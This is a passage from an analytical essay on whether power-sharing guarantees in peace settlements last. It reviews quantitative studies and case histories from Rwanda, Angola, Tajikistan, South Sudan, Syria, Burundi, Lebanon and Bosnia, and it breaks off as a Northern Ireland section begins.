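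That study measures democracy, not peace, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Mueller and Rauh found that violence fell most in countries where people gained access to justice and impartial administration, and that a more equal distribution of political power had no clear link with violence. A court that protects a weaker side's members could help that side more than a few ministers who can be outvoted, but only where the ruler cannot replace the court's judges.

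Parties to civil wars have almost stopped adopting Lijphart's consociational model. Nagle (2025), in *The end of consociational power-sharing?*, finds that no new consociations have ended civil wars in recent years, although advocates have proposed them for Yemen, Syria and Ukraine. He blames an unsupportive international context and the complexity of current conflicts. SEPAD's *Is Power-Sharing Dead?* likewise cites the lack of outside powers willing to promote such pacts. If lasting terms appeared mainly when outsiders pressed for them, that pressure may partly explain Johnson's results, even though her peacekeeper variable shows no effect.

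### Whether good terms cause peace

Peace terms are not assigned at random. Governments that intend to keep their word may be more willing to write permanent guarantees into a constitution, and their settlements would last longer even if the guarantees had no effect.

Suppose there are 100 settlements, half of them signed by governments that sincerely want peace. Conflict ends in 80 percent of the sincere cases and 20 percent of the others, whatever the terms. Sincere governments grant constitutional power-sharing in 20 settlements, and the others do so in only 2. Conflict would then end after about 75 percent of the constitutional settlements and 43 percent of the rest. This gap would come entirely from the kind of government that signed.

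Johnson found that the conditions of a conflict did not predict the terms of its settlement, which is some reassurance, but her measures do not cover sincerity or private knowledge that the other side is exhausted. The objection is also limited, because with the numbers in the invented example, selection alone could not raise the success rate above 80 percent. Selection alone could explain Johnson's 94 percent only if the governments involved had a peace that was almost certain to hold from the start.

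Selection can also make guarantees look less effective than they are. Mueller and Rauh found that parties were far more likely to sign power-sharing agreements in the months when the forecast risk of violence was highest. Violence that follows an agreement may therefore result from the risk that was already present when the parties signed, rather than from the agreement itself. Transitional coalitions may look worse for a similar reason, if enemies who deeply distrust each other can agree on nothing more permanent. Some of the gap between Johnson's 22 and 94 percent would then reflect how much the parties trusted each other when they signed.

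Kartsonaki, who helped to build PAIC, examined 147 agreements from ten peace processes that had each relapsed into violence at least once. She recommends terms that keep the parties talking after they sign: regular meetings, reviews of how far they have carried out the agreement, and procedures for settling disputes. These terms seem sensible for a weaker side, which needs a way to complain before it loses its share. But the study includes no processes that avoided relapse, so it cannot show whether such terms prevent it.

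### Peace without the share

Almost all these studies count a settlement as a success if the fighting stops. A settlement would therefore count as a success even if the weaker side had lost its posts and could no longer fight. Earlier models predict this outcome, since a disarmed group may gain nothing by returning to war over a broken promise. Johnson's data would not distinguish between a guarantee that keeps a disarmed side quiet and one that protects its share.

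There are few figures on what happened to the former rebels. The Berghof Foundation's *Mediating the political transformation of non-state armed groups* reports that more than a third of the armed groups that signed peace agreements between 1975 and 2018 later took part in formal party politics. This figure measures only participation, since some of the other groups may never have wanted to become parties, and a party that contests elections may win no seats.

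Ottmann's month-by-month data come closer to measuring a share, because they record when rebels took over ministries and when they left them. Rebels held cabinet posts after 28 of the 65 settlements in his data, and averaged about six posts in the months when they held any. But he counted ministries to explain violence, so his results do not show which terms kept rebels in office. His count also does not measure the money or authority that came with each ministry.

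Johnson counts Mozambique's 1992 agreement as a success, and so do Kumek and colleagues, who use a longer window of 15 years. Both use the usual measure, which records only whether armed violence stopped, so neither result reflects the missing ranks and pensions. Both windows had also closed by the time RENAMO went back to war in 2013.

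## Case histories of guarantees that collapsed or wore away

Under the 1997 agreement that ended Tajikistan's civil war, the opposition gave up its army in return for 30 percent of government posts. By 2015 it had lost almost all of those posts, and the supreme court had banned its main party. The settlement still counts as a success by the usual measure, because the war has not resumed. A case history can trace what happened to the posts and show who broke a promise, when, and how. The five settlements that follow all ended badly for at least one signatory, so they can show how guarantees fail but not how often.

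### Rwanda, 1993–94

The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mostly Tutsi exiles, invaded Rwanda from Uganda in October 1990. President Juvénal Habyarimana's government drew its support from the Hutu majority, and Tutsi were at most about 15 percent of the population. By early 1993 the rebels had the better army. In February they broke a ceasefire, roughly doubled the territory they held and stopped about 30 kilometres from the capital, Kigali, which French troops were helping to protect.

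The Arusha Accords of August 1993 reflected that advance far more than they reflected population. The two sides' forces would merge into an army of 13,000 and a gendarmerie of 6,000. The RPF would supply 40 percent of the troops and half of the officers in the chain of command, from headquarters down to battalions. It also received five of the 21 cabinet posts, including the interior ministry, and 11 of the 70 seats in a transitional assembly. Habyarimana's party, the MRND, received the same number of posts and seats and kept the defence ministry. Most of the rest went to domestic opposition parties. These arrangements were temporary. PA-X's *Protocol of Agreement between the Government of the Republic of Rwanda* (1993), the entry for the military terms in the University of Edinburgh's database of peace agreements, classes them as interim.

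The government's troops and the politicians around the president stood to lose a great deal. The government had more than 30,000 men under arms, and its 60 percent share of the new forces came to only 11,400 places, so at least 18,000 soldiers and gendarmes would have to go home. The protocol articles reproduced in Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization* left joint command councils to decide when to separate the men they would keep from those they would dismiss. For months, nobody in the barracks knew whether he would be kept. In the cabinet, if ministers could not agree, two-thirds of them could decide, so blocking a decision took eight votes. The MRND had five and needed at least three more from rival parties.

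Those parties were already splitting. Some of their leaders joined a movement that called itself Hutu Power, which gained support in October 1993 when Tutsi officers murdered Burundi's elected Hutu president. Each wing of a split party claimed its cabinet posts, and the quarrel gave Habyarimana a reason to keep postponing the new government. He had dismissed the parts of the accords agreed by late 1992 as "pieces of paper". The CDR, an extremist Hutu party, had no place in the transitional institutions.

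The accords set a deadline of 37 days for installing the new institutions, supervised by a United Nations force. According to theoffice.rw, whose account favours the RPF, the RPF kept its side of the bargain by sending 600 soldiers and its future ministers to Kigali in December 1993. The UN force of about 2,500 soldiers arrived late and was not allowed to seize hidden weapons, and the transitional government never took office.

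On 6 April 1994 unknown attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane. Within hours the Presidential Guard and party militias began killing the politicians who would have joined the new government, including the prime minister. They also killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its soldiers, and the Security Council cut the peacekeeping force to 270. In about a hundred days soldiers, militiamen and civilians murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The RPF went back to war, controlled most of the country by July, and took the posts the accords had assigned to the MRND.

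The RPF's 40 percent of the army was far above the Tutsi share of the population, but hardly more than its military strength could justify, since it went on to defeat the government outright. Burundi's Tutsi minority later received an even larger part of the army in a settlement that lasted much longer. The danger in Rwanda came from men who were about to lose their positions and could still give orders to troops. The RPF's guarantees also covered only the RPF, not Tutsi civilians inside Rwanda, who had no army and had not signed the settlement. Many of these civilians were killed when it failed.

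### Angola, 1991–94

In Angola, one of the signatories broke the settlement. The MPLA government and UNITA, the rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi, signed the Bicesse Accords in May 1991 after sixteen years of war. UNITA had about 50,000 soldiers. The government had at least twice as many, and it held the capital and the oil revenue. But it was losing the Cuban troops who had fought beside it, and it had repeatedly failed to drive UNITA out of the south-east.

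The two sides agreed on new armed forces of 50,000. Each would provide 20,000 men for the land army, and the government, which alone had ships and aircraft, would at first supply the navy and air force. UNITA would therefore supply about 40 percent of the total, much more than its numbers warranted. It had no guaranteed share of power outside the army. The MPLA would govern until an election in September 1992, and whoever won the presidency would appoint every minister and provincial governor.

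The parties were to police the agreement themselves through a joint commission, with Portugal, the United States and the Soviet Union as observers. The United Nations sent about 350 military observers, but no troops, to check that the parties were doing so.

President José Eduardo dos Santos won 49.6 percent of the vote and Savimbi 40.1 percent, which meant a second round. The UN mission judged the vote generally free and fair, but Savimbi alleged fraud, and his generals left the new army within days. Around the end of October, government forces and armed civilians in Luanda killed many UNITA members, including its vice-president. By early 1993 UNITA had overrun most of the countryside and several provincial capitals.

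Johnson calls this pre-emptive defection. She describes the parties as keeping to their timetable, but although they held the election on schedule, they were far behind on the armies. On voting day the new army had fewer than 10,000 of its planned 50,000 men. Most of UNITA's fighters were still under UNITA's command, so Savimbi could go back to war.

By November 1994 the government had retaken most of the cities, and UNITA accepted a second agreement, the Lusaka Protocol, which provided much of what the first had lacked. It gave UNITA four ministries, seven deputy minister posts, three provincial governorships and the 70 parliamentary seats it had won in 1992. The UN sent about 7,000 peacekeepers. But UNITA held back many of its best troops and weapons and kept selling diamonds from the areas it controlled, and full-scale war returned at the end of 1998. Savimbi may have feared what would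 happen to him once he disarmed, or he may have been unwilling to accept anything less than the presidency. His behaviour fits both explanations, but better guarantees could have reduced only the fear.

### Tajikistan, 1997–2015

Tajikistan's opposition did disarm. Civil war began there in 1992, soon after independence, between the government of Emomali Rahmonov (later Rahmon) and the United Tajik Opposition, an alliance of Islamists, democrats and groups from the eastern valleys. The opposition could not take the capital, but the government could not drive it out of the mountains. Russia backed the government, Iran had influence with the opposition, and both pressed harder for a deal after the Taliban captured Kabul in 1996.

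The agreement of June 1997 reserved 30 percent of executive posts in the ministries and local government for the opposition, along with a quarter of the seats on the electoral commission. Opposition fighters would join the national army, at first in their own units. A National Reconciliation Commission, with 13 members from each side and the opposition's leader, Said Abdullo Nuri, as chair, would oversee the transition. Eight states, including Russia and Iran, acted as guarantors along with the United Nations and two other international organisations.

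For about three years the opposition had leverage over the government. When appointments stalled, Nuri suspended his side's work in the commission until they resumed. The government also needed his fighters. In November 1998 Mahmud Khudoiberdiev, a rebel colonel with ties to northern politicians whom the settlement had left out, seized government buildings in the north, and opposition units helped the army drive him off within days. This fits Ottmann's finding that rebel ministers are associated with less fighting against groups outside a settlement. It also meant that the opposition's value to the government depended on the presence of other armed groups to fight.

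The guarantees then disappeared one at a time.

- *Non-payment.* The government filled the quota slowly in the ministries and never fully in the districts.
- *Expiry.* The quota and the commission belonged to a transition that ended with the elections of early 2000. The Islamic Renaissance Party, the core of the old alliance, won two of the 63 seats in the lower house, and the UN observers left that May.
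- *Dismissal.* Rahmonov removed former opposition figures over the following years. In 2006 he abolished the ministry he had created for Mirzo Ziyoev, the opposition's most powerful commander, who died in a clash in 2009. A former industry minister who announced a new party in 2013 received a 26-year prison sentence.
- *Amendment.* Changes to the constitution in 1999 lengthened the president's term, and others in 2003 let him run again. In 2016 voters approved, by the official count, an end to term limits for Rahmon and a ban on religious parties, which the constitution had allowed since 1999 as part of the peace.

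In March 2015 the Islamic Renaissance Party lost its two seats. That September a deputy defence minister who had fought for the opposition and joined the army under the agreement led an armed attack near the capital. The government blamed the party, which denied any involvement, and the supreme court declared it a terrorist organisation. Two of its deputy leaders later received life sentences, while its chairman was abroad.

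Nobody had to renounce the agreement. Most of the steps were lawful under rules that the government wrote or could change, and no single step was worth a war to the people it hurt. A commander who lost his ministry in 2006 would have had to persuade others who still had theirs to fight for him. The commanders also had less to fight with, because the separate units had dissolved into the army, the Afghan sanctuary had gone, and hundreds of thousands of young men were working in Russia. This matches the shifting-power calculation, in which a side that could no longer win a war settled for a small fraction of what it had been promised.

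Tajikistan's war did not resume, apart from local fighting in the east, and for most Tajiks peace mattered more than who ran the ministries. The opposition's leaders also knew in 1997 that the quota was temporary and expected it to be replaced by elections, which the government controlled.

### South Sudan since 2015

South Sudan's rebels lost their share of power even though they kept their army. The country became independent from Sudan in 2011, and in December 2013 war broke out between forces loyal to President Salva Kiir and followers of Riek Machar, whom Kiir had dismissed as vice-president. By 2015 neither side had won. Machar's movement, the SPLM-IO, was strong in the oil-producing north-east, while Kiir held the capital, Juba, with help from Ugandan troops.

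Kiir signed the agreement of August 2015 under threat of international sanctions and with a long list of reservations. It gave his side 16 of 30 ministries and the SPLM-IO ten, and made Machar first vice-president. The two armies would keep their own commanders until they unified, which was due within eighteen months. Bell and colleagues warn that military power-sharing can leave "forces within forces" inside one nominal structure, and the agreement provided for such an arrangement during the transition. Machar returned to Juba in April 2016 with about 1,400 soldiers, and Kiir had many more in the city. In July fighting broke out between the two men's bodyguards during a meeting at the presidential palace and spread through the city. Machar fled on foot to the Democratic Republic of Congo.

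Kiir left the rebels' posts in place but gave Machar's to Taban Deng Gai, who had been Machar's chief negotiator, and the unity government carried on with a cooperative part of the SPLM-IO. Foreign governments protested a little and then worked with the new vice-president.

After two more years of war, in which the SPLM-IO lost its headquarters at Pagak, the parties signed a revised agreement in September 2018.

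| | 2015 agreement | 2018 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries | 30 | 35 |
| Kiir's side | 16 (53%) | 20 (57%) |
| SPLM-IO | 10 (33%) | 9 (26%) |
| Others | 4 (13%) | 6 (17%) |
| Vice-presidents | 2 | 5 |

Machar became first vice-president again, one of five vice-presidents. The cabinet share of his movement, the SPLM-IO, had fallen by about a quarter, while the government's had grown slightly even though more parties shared the cabinet. The bargaining models predict roughly this shift after a defeat, but the increase in parties may also explain some of it, since part of the SPLM-IO's loss went to other opposition groups.

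The armies again stayed separate. The parties planned a unified force of 83,000, and the first units finished training in August 2022, more than two years after the unity government took office. Many of the soldiers waited in their camps without weapons, pay or orders. In March 2023 Kiir dismissed the defence minister, Angelina Teny, who is Machar's wife, and moved the ministry to his own party, although the agreement had assigned it to the SPLM-IO. Machar objected but stayed in the government.

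In March 2025 an armed group overran an army garrison at Nasir, in the north-east. The government blamed Machar and put him under house arrest, and in September it charged him with treason, murder and crimes against humanity. Another faction of the SPLM-IO had meanwhile chosen an interim leader and kept its ministers in the cabinet, much as Taban Deng had in 2016. The trial of Machar and seven others was still going on in late 2026. At its 125th hearing, on 28 October, Machar testified for the third time and called the case political, according to allAfrica's *Sud-Soudan* (2026). *South Sudan Judge Warns Security Forces* (Diarra, 2026) reports that on 4 December, after the defence complained of intimidation, the presiding judge told security agencies not to keep the public out.

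In 2022 and again in 2024, the parties postponed the election that should end South Sudan's transition, the second time from December 2024 to 22 December 2026. Xinhua's *South Sudan sets Dec. 22 date for first post-independence elections* (2026) attributes the delays to disagreements over unifying the security forces, writing a constitution and preparing the vote. In November 2026 the electoral commission moved the date to 11 February 2027 without giving a reason. ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026) adds that a caretaker administration had replaced the unity government in September, and that the commission announced the delay on the day voter registration was due to begin, when it had still not published where people should register. Meanwhile, clashes between Kiir's forces and Machar's followers have grown deadlier, according to RFI's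 *South Sudan Postpones First National Elections Until February* (2026).

A February vote would take place with the main opposition leader on trial and no unified army to protect whoever loses. Kiir's party has been holding primaries, and the head of the UN mission told the Security Council that other parties had shown little electoral activity. Machar's followers could go on fighting because they had kept their own troops, but they could not hold ministries in a capital that Kiir's soldiers controlled.

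### Syria, 2025–26

Syria is a cleaner test of whether terms change with the territory each side holds, because the same two parties put terms in writing several times in less than a year, and one of them lost most of its territory in between. The Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) had been the main American ally against Islamic State. At the start of 2026, the SDF and its civilian administration held more than a quarter of Syria and around 80 percent of its oil deposits, according to *The dismantling of the Kurdish quasi-state* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. The rebels who had overthrown Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 now governed from Damascus under Ahmad al-Sharaa.

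Al-Sharaa and the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, signed a first agreement on 10 March 2025. Its eight articles promised the Kurds their constitutional rights and a ceasefire, and provided for merging all civil and military institutions in the north-east, including the oil fields, into the state by the end of the year. PA-X's *Framework agreement signed by His Excellency President Ahmad Al-Sharaa* (2025), which contains the full text, records no power-sharing of any kind, third party or enforcement mechanism. The SDF still had its army and its oil, and the agreement did not settle whether its units would join the national army intact.

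Talks on that point lasted until the deadline. In December, Reuters' *Exclusive-Syria, Kurdish forces race to save integration deal ahead of deadline* (2025) reported that Damascus was open to keeping the SDF's roughly 50,000 fighters in three divisions and some smaller brigades, if the SDF gave up some chains of command and let other army units into its territory. On 4 January the SDF refused to let those units in, according to *Preventing Further Escalation in Syria’s North East*, an analysis published during the January crisis. Two days later government troops moved into Kurdish-held districts of Aleppo. In the offensive that followed, Arab towns rose against the SDF and its Arab fighters changed sides. By 18 January the SDF had lost around 80 percent of the territory it held at the start of the month, according to the EU asylum agency's country report *Syrian Democratic Forces*.

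| Date | SDF territory | Its fighters | Political terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025, signed | About a quarter of Syria | Join the state; form left open | Constitutional rights for Kurds, no posts |
| Around New Year 2026, offered | About a quarter of Syria | Three divisions and two or three brigades | Drafts with a decentralised regional administration |
| 18 January 2026, signed | About a fifth of its former area | Join one by one, after vetting | SDF submits a list of candidates for senior posts |
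| 29 January 2026, signed | No larger | Three brigades in one division, a fourth elsewhere | SDF nominates a provincial governor and a deputy defence minister |

The New Year offer is the fairest baseline for judging the January agreements, because the March text was too vague. In two weeks, as the front line moved, the terms went from letting the SDF keep three divisions to letting it keep no units. The text of 18 January, which Rudaw's *Damascus, SDF sign second integration agreement, halt fighting* (2026) prints in full, also required it to hand over all of Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor provinces, together with all border crossings and oil and gas fields.

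The SDF's terms improved eleven days later, although it had won back no ground. The agreement of 29 January, published in Kurdistan24's *Details of SDF–Damascus Agreement Revealed as Full Text Emerges*, restored whole units for the SDF and kept all military forces out of the cities. Three of the four brigades would hold about 16,000 fighters, according to Al Majalla's *How the US got the SDF to capitulate to Damascus*, or about a third of the earlier 50,000. Four brigades are also about a third of what three divisions and a few brigades would have contained, assuming three brigades per division.

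Advancing further had become riskier for the government. It had taken mainly Arab areas, where many people welcomed it, but the next advance would have gone into Kurdish cities that the remaining fighters would have defended street by street. It would also have damaged relations with Washington, which was mediating. In the bargaining models, the stronger side concedes more when continued war would do it more harm, so a defeated force that is still dangerous in its home area can get more than its territory alone would suggest.

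The defeat also showed that the SDF was weaker than its territory had made it look. OSW notes that Arabs made up at least 60 percent of the population under SDF rule and that the SDF had counted on American military help that did not come. In Fearon's terms, the two sides' combined estimates of their chances had been too high for any division to satisfy both. Three weeks of fighting, in which each side lost around a thousand soldiers, brought the estimates closer together. But American support and the front line shifted in the same period, so it is unclear from this case how much each changed the terms.

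The later stages went more quietly than many had expected. Alalouni (2026), in *From agreement to dissolution*, a timeline from the Syrian state news agency, traces the handover of towns, offices and fighters through the spring, and on 25 August Abdi announced that the SDF no longer existed as an independent force. In *How pressure and months of stalling finally brought about the SDF’s dissolution*, Oweis (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that long American pressure had made holding out futile. In the Arabic-language report *Mazloum Abdi in the Presidency*, Ibrahim (2026) quotes an SDF leader as saying that the dissolution followed understandings about the future of several SDF leaders in state institutions, so at least some commanders may keep a role.

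The position of ordinary Kurds depends on promises from Damascus. On 16 January, in the middle of the offensive, al-Sharaa issued a decree that recognised Kurdish language rights and gave citizenship to stateless Kurds. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of him, argues that he bypassed the SDF to weaken its support and to show that Damascus alone sets the terms. A president can also withdraw a decree. Aldroubi (2026) reported in *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved* that those rights were still not in the constitution in late August 2026. The SDF, which might have insisted on them, dissolved a few days later.

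### Ways a guarantee fails

These histories contain four different mechanisms, and some settlements went through more than one.

| Mechanism | Who ends the guarantee | When | What makes it possible | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded spoilers | People who lose by the deal | Before or soon after it takes effect | They still command troops or militias | Rwanda 1994 |
| Defection before disarmament | The weaker side | When it sees that it will lose power | It still has an army and an income | Angola 1992 and 1998 |
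| Slow capture | The stronger side | Over years | It controls appointments, courts and elections | Tajikistan after 2000, South Sudan's ministries |
| Rewriting after defeat | The stronger side, with the loser's signature | Just after a lost battle or campaign | The loser now expects less from war | South Sudan 2018, Syria 2026 |

Excluding groups from a settlement matters most when they can reach the centre of power. Khudoiberdiev's men in Tajikistan were on the edge of the country and faced both signatories, while Rwanda's excluded hardliners were inside the Presidential Guard. Exclusion can also teach small groups that they can win a place in a settlement through violence. Bell and colleagues give the example of Sudan's 2005 agreement, which covered only two of more than two dozen armed groups, and some of the others then fought harder to win places in the army. Including everyone also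 causes problems, because each new party takes a share of power, and South Sudan ended up with five vice-presidents.

Disarming early exposes a side to capture, but keeping its army lets it return to war, so preventing one failure can cause the other. Armies also rarely merge on schedule. Bell and colleagues cite a finding that only a third of military power-sharing terms were fully carried out. Angola and South Sudan both spent their transitions with their armies half merged, so each side could still attack and neither felt safe.

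Outsiders took part in all five settlements. The Security Council withdrew most of its force from Rwanda when the killing began, and Angola's first observers had no troops to back them up. In the other three cases, the outsiders achieved much of what they wanted, which did not require the weaker side to keep its share of power. Tajikistan's guarantors had a quiet border with Afghanistan, South Sudan's mediators had a unity government to deal with after Machar fled, and the United States had a single partner in Syria against Islamic State.

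Rewriting a guarantee after defeat differs from slowly capturing it because the loser signs the new terms, knowing roughly what it can still win. Mukherjee found that peace lasts longer when a clear victor offers to share power, so the Syrian terms may hold better than South Sudan's did. If they hold because the SDF can no longer contest them, the number of Kurdish brigades, governors and ministers in a few years will be a better measure of the guarantee than the absence of fighting.

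## Case histories of guarantees that held

Burundi's peace talks took place in Arusha, the Tanzanian town where Rwanda's parties had signed their failed accords. Burundi has the same two main ethnic groups as Rwanda in similar proportions, with Hutu making up about 85 percent of the population and Tutsi about 14 percent. Between 2000 and 2005 the Tutsi obtained 40 percent of the cabinet and the National Assembly and half of the army, and the electoral commission was still applying the parliamentary quotas in 2025. Every group described below kept a guaranteed share for at least as long as its settlement promised, so these cases, like the failures, cannot show how often guarantees work.

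### Burundi since 2000

Tutsi officers had dominated Burundi's army and state for most of the time since independence. In October 1993 some of them murdered Melchior Ndadaye, the country's first elected Hutu president, and the civil war that followed killed about 300,000 people. In 2000 the army still held the capital but could not destroy the Hutu rebels. According to the British Academy's *Navigating inclusion in peace settlements*, neighbouring states had also placed an embargo on Burundi after Pierre Buyoya, a Tutsi officer, took power in a 1996 coup, and this pressure led to peace talks.

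The government, the National Assembly and 17 parties signed the Arusha Agreement in August 2000, most of them reluctantly. PA-X's *Arusha Peace and Reconciliation Agreement for Burundi* (2000) lists the mediator Nelson Mandela, three regional presidents and the UN Secretary-General among the co-signatories. The two main rebel armies stayed out. One, the CNDD-FDD, joined in 2003 and won the 2005 elections, and the other stopped fighting in 2009. Both had to accept the Arusha principles before they could enter politics.

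The constitution of 2005 fixed the shares.

- **Cabinet:** at most 60 percent Hutu and 40 percent Tutsi, with the defence and police ministers from different groups.
- **National Assembly:** 60 percent Hutu and 40 percent Tutsi, plus three members from the small Twa minority.
- **Senate:** half Hutu and half Tutsi, plus three Twa.
- **Army and police:** no more than half from any one ethnic group.

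Laws needed a two-thirds majority. The smallest Assembly the constitution allowed had 100 Hutu and Tutsi members plus three Twa, so a law needed 69 votes, and the Hutu and Twa members together had only 63. Any party with 5 percent of the vote could also claim a proportionate number of ministries.

Vandeginste and Raffoul (2023) think the draft constitution in the Arusha Agreement mainly reflected the balance of power at the time. That explains why the Tutsi, who commanded the army, got far more than their numbers warranted, but not why the quotas outlasted that balance.

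One reason these guarantees held is that the parties wrote them into the constitution. *The Ties That Bind* (Nathan 2019) argues that this makes promises credible because a constitution stands above ordinary laws, and finds that 20 of 34 comprehensive peace agreements from 1989 to 2012 expressly called for constitutional reform. In Burundi, a constitutional amendment needed the votes of four-fifths of the Assembly. President Pierre Nkurunziza tried to change the constitution in March 2014 but fell short, even though every Assembly member from his party, the CNDD-FDD, voted in favour.

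The quotas also benefited the Hutu majority. Tutsi officers had mostly kept Hutu out of the army, so getting half of it was a large gain, and both groups had a reason to defend the figure. Daily contact in the new army may have helped too. Soldiers of the old army who were just young enough to stay in the mixed force later showed less ethnic prejudice than those just too old to stay.

A third reason is the electoral system. UN Women's *Constitution of the Republic of Burundi 2005, as amended to 2018* (2018) reproduces the rule that at most two of any three successive candidates on a party's list may belong to the same ethnic group. Every party therefore needed Tutsi candidates, and the main contest shifted from one between Hutu and Tutsi to one between former Hutu rebel movements. Vandeginste and Raffoul report no large-scale violence between Hutu and Tutsi since 2005.

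The same rule let the ruling party fill the Tutsi quota with its own people. Tutsi negotiators had feared that "unrepresentative Tutsis" would take the seats and proposed that each group elect its own representatives, but the Hutu parties and the mediators refused. In 2005, five of the nine Tutsi ministers belonged to a mainly Tutsi party. By 2020, 39 of the CNDD-FDD's 86 Assembly members were Tutsi. The ruling party had meanwhile split UPRONA, the main Tutsi-led party, and under a 2009 change to the electoral code, any member who defied party orders lost their seat.

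Vandeginste (2020), in *Burundi's institutional landscape after the 2020 elections*, notes that Tutsi members never used their veto. The minority that blocked the Assembly for several months in 2007 and 2008 included both Hutu and Tutsi. According to Vandeginste, Burundians call Tutsi dignitaries who merely follow the party line *imperekeza*, a word they once used for Hutu the old Tutsi regime brought into its government.

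In 2018 Nkurunziza bypassed parliament and changed the constitution by referendum. The new text kept the ethnic quotas for the cabinet, parliament, army and police. But it ended the Tutsi veto by letting ordinary laws pass with a simple majority, and it took away parties' right to ministries. It also removed a constraint on the ruling party by dropping the quota for the intelligence service, which opponents of the regime greatly fear. A new quota for the courts helped Hutu, because Tutsi lawyers had long predominated there.

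Article 289 of the same constitution gave Burundi's Senate five years to evaluate the quotas and recommend ending or extending them. The Senate opened this review on 31 July 2023, when 34 of its 36 elected members belonged to the ruling party. Le Renouveau reported that most participants at one consultation with officials from several ministries opposed ending the quotas.

The quotas were still in use at the elections of June 2025. The CNDD-FDD won all 100 elected seats in the Assembly with 96.5 percent of the vote, according to International IDEA's *Burundi* (2025), after the authorities had barred the main opposition party. The electoral commission then had to add eight Hutu members to restore the 60–40 balance, the Burundian news agency ABP (2025) reported. A ruling party that feared its Tutsi members would not have elected more of them than the quota required. The party also won every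 seat in the Senate, again with one Hutu and one Tutsi from each province.

Nzopfabarushe and Ntakirutimana (2026), in *La consolidation de l'autoritarisme à l'épreuve de la fragilité macroéconomique persistante*, call the result in Burundi de facto one-party rule. The country votes for a president on 3 May 2027, and eleven small parties have already pledged to support the incumbent, Évariste Ndayishimiye, according to The Rio Times' *Eleven Burundi Parties Back Ruling Candidate* (2026). Tutsi have kept their posts and, so far, their safety, but a party led by Hutu former rebels decides which Tutsi get the posts.

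### Lebanon since 1943

Lebanon's Christians have held a fixed share of parliament for more than eighty years. When Lebanon became independent from France in 1943, its Christian and Muslim leaders made an unwritten bargain, the National Pact. The president would be a Maronite, from the largest Christian church, and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim. Parliament would have six Christians for every five Muslims. The ratio roughly followed the 1932 census, which found a narrow Christian majority. No government has held a census since, and by the 1970s Muslims outnumbered Christians in almost every estimate.

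Lebanon's civil war of 1975 to 1990 killed perhaps 150,000 people. Parliament had 54 Christian and 45 Muslim seats when its surviving members met at Taif, in Saudi Arabia, in October 1989. By then Syrian troops occupied much of the country and the Christians were divided. The Taif Agreement gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats, which reduced the Christian share by less than five percentage points, and shifted much of the president's power to a cabinet that was half Christian and half Muslim. General Michel Aoun, who headed a rival government, rejected the deal until a Syrian offensive drove him out in October 1990. The main Christian militia disarmed the following year.

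Christians are now probably about a third of Lebanon's population, and no Christian force could win a civil war, yet they still hold 64 of the 128 seats in parliament. One reason is that several groups share the other half. Sunnis and Shia have 27 seats each, the Druze 8 and the Alawites 2. Cutting the Christian share to a third would free 21 seats, or about ten each for Sunnis and Shia if they split them evenly. But neither can be sure of getting half, and each would rather leave the seats with Christians than see the other take them. Reopening the allocation could also restart a war.

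Syria, which policed the settlement until it withdrew in 2005, had another reason to leave the ratio alone. Under the electoral laws at the time, Muslim voters chose many of the Christian members, so Syria's allies could control Christian seats much as Burundi's ruling party controls Tutsi ones. A new law in 2017 gave Christian voters more influence over who represents them.

Changes in military strength therefore altered other parts of the bargain. Hezbollah, the Shia movement that kept its weapons after the war, seized western Beirut in May 2008. A deal signed in Qatar two weeks later gave its alliance 11 of the 30 cabinet posts, enough to block major decisions, which need a two-thirds majority. The parity between Christians and Muslims did not change.

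The Christians also kept a place in the army. Its commander is by custom a Maronite, and every president elected since 1998 had previously held that post, including Joseph Aoun, who took office in January 2025.

### Bosnia since 1995

In Bosnia, the outside guarantor never left. The 1992–1995 war between Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims), Serbs and Croats killed about 100,000 people. Serbs were 31 percent of the pre-war population but held around 70 percent of the territory until the summer of 1995, when Croat and Bosniak offensives and NATO bombing cut this to about half. The Dayton Agreement gave 49 percent of the country to the Serb entity, Republika Srpska, and 51 percent to a Federation of Bosniaks and Croats. The Serb share was therefore much closer to the territory Serbs held at the end of the war than to their share of the population.

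Dayton wrote its bargain into law more fully than most settlements, since Bosnia's constitution is an annex to the peace agreement. The presidency has one Bosniak, one Serb and one Croat member. Each group has five of the 15 seats in the upper house and can block a law by declaring it harmful to a vital national interest. In the lower house, two-thirds of the members from either of Bosnia's two entities can also block a law. Republika Srpska elects 14 of the 42 members, so ten of its members can do this.

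At first, about 60,000 NATO-led troops enforced the military terms. The civilian guarantor was the High Representative, an international official who gained the power in 1997 to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. High Representatives created a state court and a border service by decree, and one removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in one day in 2004. Under strong outside pressure, the wartime armies merged into a single force at the start of 2006, with places divided among the groups roughly according to their shares of the population in the 1991 census.

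Part of Bosnia's settlement would probably survive if its outside guarantor left. Republika Srpska has its own parliament, police and taxes, and it can protect its vetoes by refusing to cooperate, so the Serbs' share of power is largely self-enforcing. The central state that Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks share is much weaker. Many of its institutions exist only because a High Representative imposed them, and Bosnian Serb leaders have often said they want to take back the powers those institutions hold.

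Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, tested the guarantee in 2023 by signing laws that rejected the decisions of the High Representative and the constitutional court. A state court convicted him in February 2025, and after he lost his appeal that August, he had to leave office and faced a six-year ban from politics. The entity's parliament barred state police and judges from its territory, then withdrew those laws in October. Voters narrowly elected his ally Siniša Karan to replace him.

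The guarantor prevailed, but it relied on Bosnian judges and police as well as foreign troops. The European Union force that replaced NATO's has only about a thousand soldiers and needs the UN Security Council to renew its mandate every year. Russia, which does not recognise the current High Representative's appointment, could veto the renewal.

### Northern Ireland since 1998

Irish republicans were far weaker than the state they fought. The Provisional IRA had perhaps a few hundred active members in the 1990s, against roughly 30,000 British soldiers and local police. About 3,500 people had died in the conflict since the late 1960s. It was between mainly Catholic nationalists, who want a united Ireland, and mainly Protestant unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom.

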